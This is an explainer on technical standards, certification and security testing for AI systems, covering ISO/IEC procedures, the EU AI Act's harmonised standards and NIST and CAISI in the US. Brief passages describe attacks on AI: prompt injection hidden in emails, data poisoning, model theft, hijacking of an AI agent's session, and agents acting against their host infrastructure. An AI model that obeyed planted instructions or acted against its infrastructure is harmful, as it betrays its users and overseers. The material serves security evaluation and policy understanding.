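# Technical standards and security evaluation for AI systems, and how they are designed

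## What standards, conformity assessment and security evaluation are

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Security evaluation is the narrower task of examining a system, and often attacking it, to find out how well it resists people who want to manipulate, corrupt or steal it. Makers of electrical goods and payment cards have worked with all three for decades. Governments, standards bodies and auditors are now extending them to artificial intelligence (AI), because buyers and regulators want a way to tell whether an AI system is secure enough to use.

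A hypothetical example helps to distinguish the terms. An energy supplier puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about bills, look up customers' accounts and issue small refunds. The supplier rents the chatbot's language model from an AI developer and adds its own instructions and documents.

### Standards, laws and benchmarks

A law binds everyone it covers, while a standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. A standard can also be more detailed. A law might require the chatbot to be "appropriately" secure, while a standard would list the attacks the supplier has to consider and the records it has to keep. Legislators sometimes combine the two. In the European Union, for example, the European Commission asks standards bodies to turn legal requirements into technical specifications known as harmonised standards.

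A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It produces a score, such as a chatbot resisting 940 of 1,000 attempts to manipulate it. It does not establish whether 940 is enough, who should have run the test or what happens when the model changes. The field's official vocabulary also separates testing from requirements. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva bodies that work through national standards organisations. ISO/IEC (2020) define testing as determining a characteristic of something according to a procedure, and a requirement as a need or expectation that someone has stated. A benchmark supplies a procedure and a measurement, and becomes part of a standard when a standards body adopts the procedure and, usually, attaches an expectation to the result.

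### How a committee makes a standard

Suppose a national standards body wants an international standard for testing customer-service chatbots against manipulation. It must follow the joint directives of ISO/IEC (2026), the first edition to apply one common procedure to both organisations. If the technology is still immature, a committee can record the idea as a preliminary item, which lapses if no one formally proposes it within 24 months.

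The formal proposal goes to a 12-week ballot, which the committee's chair can shorten to eight weeks. Only the votes of participating members count. These are the national bodies that have signed up to active work in that committee. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also commit experts to the project. A country's no vote doesn't count unless it gives a reason.

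The experts then form a working group and write a working draft. ISO explains in its public guide that they take part as individuals, not as national delegates. Once they agree on a text, it goes to the national bodies as a committee draft, with eight weeks for comments and 16 at most. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it may need several drafts before the chair decides there is consensus. The chair can skip the committee draft stage if the working group's text already has enough support.

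ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and add that it need not imply unanimity. The committee's leadership decides case by case who counts as an important part of those interests. Objectors have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they cannot veto a standard. If a consumer group kept opposing the chatbot standard, the committee might record its opposition in the minutes and go ahead.

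The public enquiry comes next. Every national body, whether or not it sits on the committee, has 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. ISO's members show the text to interested parties in their own countries and base their votes on the comments. Some other organisations take comments only from their members or from a selected group, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service.

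The enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. The second condition means that countries that took no part in the drafting can affect the result. If only the 24 participating members vote, and they favour the chatbot standard by 18 to 6, it passes. If ten other countries also vote, seven for and three against, the draft fails because 9 of the 34 votes, more than a quarter, are negative.

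A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee does make technical changes, it normally sends out a final draft for a six-week vote under the same thresholds, and the technical content can no longer change after that point. The default periods for votes and comments add up to 38 weeks, not counting time for writing or meetings. A project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months lapses automatically unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to 12 months. A committee that cannot settle every technical point in time can instead publish a Technical Specification while it continues to seek agreement.

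### Four kinds of standard

Terminology standards define terms. ISO/IEC 22989 does this for AI, and other documents refer to it. For example, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, maps its principles to the life-cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989.

Process standards describe how to carry out an activity. ISO/IEC 23894, for instance, gives organisations guidance on managing AI-related risk. Product and test-method standards specify the properties a product must have or how to measure them. One example is ISO/IEC 4213, which covers measuring the performance of machine learning models. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, recommends it as a reference point for evaluation.

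Management system standards set requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI.

Some documents fit more than one category. ETSI's standard has "models and systems" in its title, which suggests a product standard, but many of its 13 principles are instructions to people, such as to raise awareness of threats, document data and prompts, and dispose of old models properly.

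### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An organisation that follows it sets policies and objectives for its use of AI, puts them into practice, checks the results, corrects what went wrong and repeats the cycle. At the energy supplier, a named person would be responsible for the chatbot, someone would have assessed its risks and chosen controls, and management would review incidents. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

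That phrase marks one limit of the certificate. Another is that, as ANSI (the American National Standards Institute) explains, a management system standard governs how an organisation chooses its objectives but leaves the choice to the organisation. Two energy suppliers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one aims to block nearly all attempts at manipulation and the other has a much lower target. According to the AIQI Consortium, a single department can also qualify, and so may a new company that is not yet fully operational, provided it has procedures and policies in place and can produce evidence of them.

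The certificate shows that an outside auditor examined a defined part of the organisation and found a working system for managing AI. This is useful because a supplier that does not know which version of the model it is running will struggle to respond to an attack. But the certificate is not evidence that this chatbot resists manipulation, keeps account data private or gives correct answers. A buyer who cares about those things needs the scope statement and separate test results.

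The European Commission has reached a similar conclusion about the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. ISO/IEC 42001 now has a European edition, which the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2026) publishes. But the Commission finds that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires of providers, and it has asked for a separate standard.

### From accreditation body to certificate

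ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the object being assessed. In first-party assessment, the assessor is the organisation that provides the object or is itself the object. If the energy supplier tests its own chatbot, the assessment is first-party, even if a consultant does the work on the supplier's behalf and under its control. In second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object. This category includes purchasers and regulators who enforce consumer protection law. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A government test of the chatbot is therefore not automatically a third-party assessment in the strict sense.

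The outcome is called a declaration when a first party issues it and a certification when a third party does. Neither is a legal guarantee by itself.

First-party assessment can find real faults. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the facial emotion recognition software from an interactive art installation and assessed it against a catalogue of system-level criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They covered two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. At first, the system's data did not contain enough demographic information to judge fairness. Technical testing then revealed further shortcomings in documentation, test procedures and consistency of performance, which they fixed. Because they assessed only one system, and had built it themselves, their finding that it eventually met the criteria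 deserves less weight than their evidence of faults that a review of paperwork alone could have missed.

Third-party certification depends on a chain of bodies. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, and it tells companies that want one to go to an external certification body. The certification body, in turn, has to show an accreditation body that it is fit for the job. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. Most countries have one main accreditor, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditors also have an international organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated. According to a notice of the same name from the international bureau of weights and measures (BIPM), it took over on 1 January 2026 from two predecessors, one of which had dealt with laboratories.

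Accreditors assess certifiers of AI management systems against two standards, both listed in UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general requirements for all bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI because, according to ISO (2025), auditors of these systems need specialised knowledge. Its contents list (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, audit time, the wording of certificates, and their suspension or withdrawal. UKAS has finished its pilot programme and now handles applications routinely. It reports that BSI, Britain's national standards body, was the first certification body it accredited for this work. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had added American accreditation to its British and Dutch ones.

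The energy supplier is at the bottom of the chain. It sets up its management system, defines a scope, such as "AI in customer service", and hires an accredited certification body. Auditors visit in two stages to read policies and risk assessments and interview staff. The length of the audit depends on the size, complexity and maturity of the system. If the evidence satisfies the certification body, it issues a certificate that the supplier can show to customers. The certification body then returns at intervals for surveillance, the repeat checks that keep the certificate valid. Companies in the customer-service business already do this. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a web page from the contact-centre software maker Genesys, presents the company's certification as proof that it applies the standard's principles and controls.

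No one in this chain has to try to trick the chatbot. Testing the chatbot is the job of a laboratory, which is accredited separately. The laboratory would attack the chatbot by an agreed procedure and report, for example, the share of attempts that succeeded. A product certification body could then use the report to decide whether the chatbot itself deserves a certificate or a mark.

### Security and safety

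What the laboratory should look for depends on what "security" covers. The supplier's engineers worry about attackers. A complaint email might carry hidden instructions that the chatbot obeys, which is called indirect prompt injection. Someone might plant false answers in a support forum that the supplier uses for training data. This is data poisoning, which ETSI defines as introducing malicious data into training datasets to compromise a system's performance or behaviour. A competitor might steal the model, or copy it by sending it thousands of questions and training another model on the answers. The chatbot can also harm customers without an attacker, for example by telling someone who smells gas to ring back on Monday.

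Security in the strict sense is resistance to the attacks. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to others, whether or not anybody attacked it. ETSI stays close to the strict sense and treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mostly does the same. It leaves out flaws that cause failure without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, so the gas answer would fall outside its scope. But it also lists misuse, alongside violations of a system's availability, integrity and privacy, which makes security harder to separate from safety. A user who talks the chatbot into writing a fraudulent email has defeated one of its controls, which is a security failure, but the person harmed is someone who took no part in the conversation.

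Autonomous AI agents blur the distinction further. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for the field, drawn up with help from more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research. It treats AI systems both as targets for theft and poisoning and as sources of threats, including agents that act against the infrastructure they run on. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits of AI, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge the company's market. But the word "security" is commonly used in both senses well beyond that firm.

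Many regimes test both safety and security under one name. The names of institutions are a poor guide to the difference. The NIST catalogue has six authors, including one who worked at the US AI Safety Institute and another who worked at its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. In Chinese, a single word, *anquan*, covers both ideas. Readers of a "security" certificate therefore have to check which attacks and which harms the assessors examined.

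### The bodies that recur

The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee SC 42 writes their AI standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, have a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. According to CEN-CENELEC, it adopts international standards where they exist and produces its own to support European law and values. ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, began in telecommunications and has a technical committee for securing AI.

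NIST is a measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce. Its AI guidance is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues state that their catalogue has no force of law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, replaced the US AI Safety Institute. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. China's TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the country's security standards for generative AI.

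### Why AI is hard to standardise

All of these bodies use procedures developed for other kinds of products. In conventional software, a programmer writes the refund limit as a rule, and an assessor can read it. An AI system's decisions come from patterns learned from data, as Autischer and colleagues point out, and no line of code specifies how the chatbot will respond to an unusual request. A standard can require that the chatbot never exceed the limit, but assessors can only sample its behaviour unless the supplier enforces the limit in ordinary software around the model. In that case, they need to see the whole system, not just the model.

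The AI developer may also replace the model behind the chatbot several times during the life of one certificate, and results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Surveillance visits at fixed intervals therefore suit a production line better than a product whose behavior can change from one week to the next. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully addresses how performance changes when developers retrain a model or switch its underlying technology.

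The range of uses also makes standards for AI models hard to write. The model that explains energy bills may also be summarising notes for a hospital and writing code for a bank, and an error rate that the energy supplier can accept could be intolerable on a ward. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk because it depends too much on the application. A committee that writes a standard for the model alone has to guess at its uses, but having a committee for every use would require a great many of them.

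Governments, standards bodies and auditors have designed their standards and assessments differently. They differ on whether assessors should examine the company, the model, or the chatbot as customers use it, and on whether the requirements should be written by committees that work by consensus or by the state. Some accept the supplier's own declaration, while others require an outside assessor, which may be a government laboratory or a private firm that the supplier pays. Some set a numerical pass mark, while others ask for a sound process or a reasoned argument, and it is unclear what any of these can prove about later models. Standards also raise questions of ownership. ISO and IEC hold the copyright in their standards and, in exceptional cases, let them depend on patented technology. ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51 pages of ISO/IEC 42001, while anyone can download ETSI's standard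 from its website.

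## Law sets the goals and standards bodies write the detail: the European Union

In the European Union, legislators decide what an AI system must achieve, and technical committees work out how a company can show that its system achieves it. European product law has divided the work this way since 1985. Before then, laws often spelled out technical details, and governments had to negotiate over them product by product. The "New Approach" limited legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating how openly committees write the AI standards. The EU overhauled the approach in 2008 as the New Legislative Framework, and a 2012 regulation set out how the Commission and the standards bodies work together. The 2024 AI Act puts AI into the same system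 as toys, lifts and medical devices.

The standards concern AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, law enforcement and migration. The second covers AI safety components of products regulated by the older laws listed in Annex I, if the product requires third-party assessment. The energy supplier's billing chatbot would probably belong to neither group. A program that ranked the supplier's job applicants would belong to the first, and the company that developed it, which the Act calls the "provider", would have to meet the requirements.

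The case for this division of labour is that elected legislators can decide that a high-risk system must withstand data poisoning, but are badly placed to specify the test. If they wrote the test into the law, they would have to amend it whenever attackers found a new method. A committee can revise a standard without changing the law.

The standards give firms legal certainty. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and without a standard the maker of the hiring program would have to persuade an authority that its reading of that word is right. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the standards describes the presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof. Once a provider complies with a standard that carries this presumption, the authorities have to disprove conformity. A provider can still use another method if it is willing to justify that method.

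### From request to presumption

The process begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission tells the standards bodies which legal requirements to cover. It sent CEN and CENELEC a first request on AI in 2023, before legislators had adopted the AI Act, and replaced it in 2025 with one that matches the final law. The work covers ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC must report their progress every six months, including how they have involved smaller companies and civil society.

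JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, then writes the drafts. Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and try to catch problems early, but they don't vote or write any of the text. The Commission holds that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. It can still comment, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

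National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry, and usually vote again on the final text. The finished standard then goes to the Commission, which checks it against criteria it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Requirements must be consistent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests must be reproducible and suited to showing compliance objectively. For AI, the Commission has decided to use its own staff for this review instead of outside consultants.

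If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it adopts a decision and publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Only this citation creates the presumption of conformity. Until then, the standard is a voluntary document without legal effect, and the Commission argues that the Court of Justice's *Public.Resource.Org* judgment on free access to standards does not yet apply to it. The Commission's 2025 request limits the presumption to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", so a provider that follows a standard on logging is not presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements.

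Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the reference. These controls became more important in 2016, when the Court of Justice stressed the Commission's duty of oversight in *James Elliott Construction*. The Commission has since moved references to standards from the communications part of the Official Journal to the legislation part.

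### The first cited standard: EN 18286

EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to complete this process, but it failed its first vote. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation distributes and a JTC 21 task group reviews, reported that the draft missed both voting thresholds in the public enquiry that closed in January 2026. One threshold is based on the number of national members in favour, and the other weights their votes by population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed how to resolve them, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March for the points still in dispute.

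EN 18286 needed a formal vote because its enquiry vote had failed. A shortcut from October 2025, described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), lets a draft skip the formal vote if its enquiry succeeds. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to the standard's catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October.

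The standard supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system and lists what it must contain. An annex gives the official correspondence between the two texts. The headings of the draft that went to enquiry already follow the article closely:

| What Article 17 requires | Where the October 2025 draft deals with it |
|---|---|
| A strategy for regulatory compliance, including the handling of modifications | Identifying regulatory requirements; strategy for compliance; changes to AI systems |
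| Procedures for design, development and quality control | Life-cycle stages; inception, design and development |
| Tests before, during and after development | Verification and validation |
| A choice of technical specifications, including standards | An annex on selecting specifications and on the other harmonised standards |
| Data management | Data management |
| Risk management | Actions to address risks |
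| Post-market monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Post-market monitoring; reporting serious incidents |
| Communication with authorities, customers and others | Communication |
| Record-keeping | Documented information |
| Management of resources, including supply | Resources; supply chain |
| Accountability of management and staff | Roles, responsibility and authorities |

The company that makes the hiring program would first have to establish which legal requirements apply and which standards it will use to meet them. Its developers would plan their tests and keep the results. If the company rents its language model from another firm, the clauses on the supply chain would apply, and if that firm replaces the model, the clauses on changes would apply too. After the sale, the company would have to monitor how the program performs, deal with faults and report serious incidents. An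 annex to the draft describes how to consult interested parties, including the people a system affects, about fundamental rights.

Much of the draft of EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and it includes a table mapping the two. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation set its own objectives, whereas in the draft "quality" means compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers, and the relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft does not require a separate management system, so a company can run both systems together.

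EN 18286 lets a provider build its management system to a text that authorities must presume sufficient for Article 17, and the provider can do so before the article applies. That is a narrower change than the one claimed in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which says the standard "changes everything". Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers the company's processes. Article 15 and a different standard cover whether the hiring program itself is secure enough.

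EN 18286, the method's first result for AI, also fits the Commission's own checklist awkwardly. Under one criterion, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The draft has one clause on competence and another on resources. Such clauses are hard to avoid because Article 17 regulates the company, and the checklist was a poor match for this type of standard.

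### The drafts still to come

The standards for the system itself are further behind. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's public quality portal, listed 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development in July. Most of those that matter for high-risk systems were still in development. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by the German standards institute, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry, give more recent dates for two of them. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

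| Subject | Draft | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026 (DIN) |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC) |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2, as numbered in February | Working group's text due to go to the Commission in February 2026, ahead of enquiry (ETUC) |
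| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 (ETUC); in development in July (Portail Qualité) |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | The same target and the same status in July |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 (Portail Qualité) |

It is unclear where robustness fits in the programme. In February, the first part of prEN 18229 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. The July data sheet lists separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, with transparency as the second part. It lists no draft with robustness in its title.

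The cybersecurity draft is planned for publication on 12 January 2027, but it will not be the only way to show that a high-risk system is secure. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, a system that meets that law's essential cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, says that this rule should now appear in both laws.

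### When standards are late or inadequate

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", its own technical texts, which give the same presumption of conformity as the committees' standards. It may do this if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver work that falls short of the request. The Commission can also issue guidance, which helps a provider interpret the law but does not shift the burden of proof.

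So far the Commission has preferred guidance to common specifications. The standards were due in August 2025, but Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that CEN-CENELEC expected to finish them in 2026. A Commission spokesperson mentioned possible "alternative solutions" at the time. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It has since begun drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards also miss the new deadline in 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

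Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The European Union's amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

Its preamble gives two main reasons. Standards, common specifications and other guidance were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act requires. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise compliance costs without justification. They also told the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time to avoid further delays.

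The postponement also gives providers more time to qualify for an exemption. If a provider has lawfully put one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling others without new certification until the design changes significantly. A lift controller could keep the exemption for many years, but a hiring program whose maker replaces its language model every few months might lose it quickly, depending on which replacements count as significant.

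This weakens the claim that the European method separates goals from details. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the AI Act's requirements could have taken effect without them. But legislators decided that companies could not reasonably be expected to comply without the details, so delays in the standards committees helped postpone the legal protection. The decision still supports the claim that firms badly want the certainty standards offer.

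### Self-assessment or a notified body

Article 43 of the AI Act provides two procedures for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements. The first is internal control, in which the provider does the assessment and no outsider has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU law.

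In the second procedure, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and audits it periodically. It also examines the technical documentation, and for this it can obtain the training and test data and demand more evidence. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it runs its own. The provider needs the resulting certificate before it can sell the system.

Internal control is the only procedure for most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure, migration and most police uses. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the technical requirements. If these do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must do the assessment.

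AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, extended to cover the AI Act's requirements. The European Union's amending regulation clarifies that including high-risk AI in a product does not automatically require the manufacturer to use a notified body. The manufacturer can still assess the product itself on the basis of harmonised standards if the product's law allows it. A system that is both part of such a product and listed in Annex III follows the product's procedure.

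Notified bodies also need time to prepare. Under the AI Act, they may assess only the kinds of system for which a member state has designated them, and the regulation defines those kinds with new codes for products, biometrics and underlying technologies. Bodies that already assess products under older laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about half a year before the rules for products apply, so bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act.

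### A first-party assessment in practice

The self-certification study of emotion recognition software by Autischer and colleagues illustrates some of the work that internal control involves. Their assessment corresponds to part of the second step, judging whether the system meets the requirements. A company would also have to examine its quality management system and its monitoring plans. It would have to assess more than reliability and fairness, because the AI Act also has requirements on matters such as logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

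A careful reader of the documentation could have noticed the missing demographic information, but the researchers found the inconsistent performance only by testing the software. Under internal control, a provider has to include test reports in its documentation, but the AI Act does not specify which tests are sufficient. A provider that chose easy tests could complete all three steps in good faith and still miss inconsistent performance. A detailed harmonised standard would reduce that risk by prescribing the tests.

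The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so using it could not have given a provider the presumption of conformity, and an authority that doubted the result would not have had to disprove it. The AI Act also classes emotion recognition as a biometric use, for which self-assessment depends on harmonised standards or common specifications. The standards on the technical requirements are still drafts, so if the high-risk rules applied today, a company that wanted to sell this software would need a notified body to assess it. The delay in JTC 21 therefore affects who assesses such systems as well as how they are assessed.

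### General standards and particular uses

JTC 21 is writing most of these standards for all sectors, and one objection is that a general standard cannot determine what is acceptable in a particular use. For example, the committee can hardly choose one error rate for both hiring programs and ambulance dispatch systems, so it may not set any.

The draft standard on risk management obliges providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN's project page, *AI Risk Management*. Two makers of dispatch systems could therefore set different limits and both follow the standard correctly. If the Commission cites the standard in this form, both could claim the presumption of conformity on risk management. Each would then have legal certainty about a limit it chose itself, even though it profits from a lenient one. Such a clause also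 seems unlikely to meet the Commission's criterion that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices, unless the rules for setting the risk criteria are strict.

Defenders of general standards can reply that a general standard would set the method, such as how to identify risks, document data and test a system, and a sector profile would add the limits for ambulances or X-ray machines. Similarly, the European Union's amending regulation calls on the Commission to request standards for companies that fall under both the AI Act and a product law. These are meant to build on the harmonised standards for each law and spare companies duplicate tests and paperwork. Under the draft of EN 18286, medical device makers, who commonly follow their own quality standard, ISO 13485, can likewise add the AI requirements to their existing processes.

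The amending regulation removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to take effect by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until machinery has its own. The Commission can exempt other products from individual AI Act requirements where their sector's law already protects people at least as well.

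The reply is convincing for products like these, which have their own laws and standards and a history of accidents to base limits on. It is weaker for the uses in Annex III. No product law covers hiring or school admissions, and the joint standards in the amending regulation are not meant for them. Unless someone writes a profile for hiring, the provider will decide how many qualified applicants its program may wrongly reject, and an authority will examine that decision only after the program is in use. Even for products, the joint standards will have to wait, because they must build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited.

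## Voluntary standards and government testing: the United States and the United Kingdom

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a general AI law that leaves standards bodies to work out the details of its requirements. Both governments favour a looser arrangement in which companies lead the writing of standards, public institutes work out how to measure AI systems, and government experts test the most capable models if the developers agree. In October 2026 Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer collaboration with industry, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026).

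The first argument for this approach is speed. In the EU, late standards helped delay the rules for hiring programs and similar systems by 16 months. In June 2026 President Trump gave American officials 60 days to design a framework for testing frontier models, and they finished by the deadline, according to an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The comparison favors the Americans, because their framework was a short document that no national standards body had to vote on.

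Voluntary testing also brings a model's developers together with people who know how to attack it. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that staff at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

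Supporters also worry that a law will lock in a poor measure. The EU AI Act uses a training threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to help identify the most powerful general-purpose models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls such a figure a screen rather than a definition of risk, and makes this point despite being a critic of the American scheme. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less arithmetic, and fine-tuning can make a model more capable without pushing it over the threshold. The European Commission can update the figure, but the law still requires it to start by counting arithmetic steps.

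### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The best-known American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 at the direction of Congress. It divides AI risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and breaks these into 72 outcomes that an organisation should try to achieve.

Under Govern, the energy supplier with the billing chatbot would keep an inventory of its AI systems and decide who is responsible for the chatbot. Under Map, it would write down what the chatbot is for, whom it could harm and how much risk the company will tolerate. Measure covers testing, including for accuracy, privacy and resistance to attack. Under Manage, the supplier would decide which risks to deal with first and make sure someone can switch the chatbot off.

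One outcome under Measure is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience. The framework does not specify which attacks to try or how many may succeed. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate and which outcomes matter to it, and warns that the suggested actions are not a checklist. An auditor therefore has no fixed requirements to check a company against. A consultant can still write that a supplier's practices "align" with the framework, but another consultant might use the word differently. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, contains requirements that an auditor can check.

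Legislators can give voluntary guidance legal weight. A 2025 Texas law offered companies a defence against some claims by the state if they substantially followed NIST's companion document on generative AI. This resembles the European presumption of conformity, but NIST did not write its guidance for judging compliance.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions.

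### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after issuing an executive order on AI in October 2023. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

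Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It became industry's main government contact for testing and focused on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy from safety, such as building human values into AI, to security against external threats.

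The testing changed less than the name. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. CAISI had an interest in this result because it is supposed to promote American technology. But it named the models and described the tests, so outsiders could check whether the comparison was fair.

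Such reports have since become rare. Days after Trump signed the 2026 order on frontier models, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the centre's director resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny office with no permanent leader, whose staff report to the White House and no longer publish their research.

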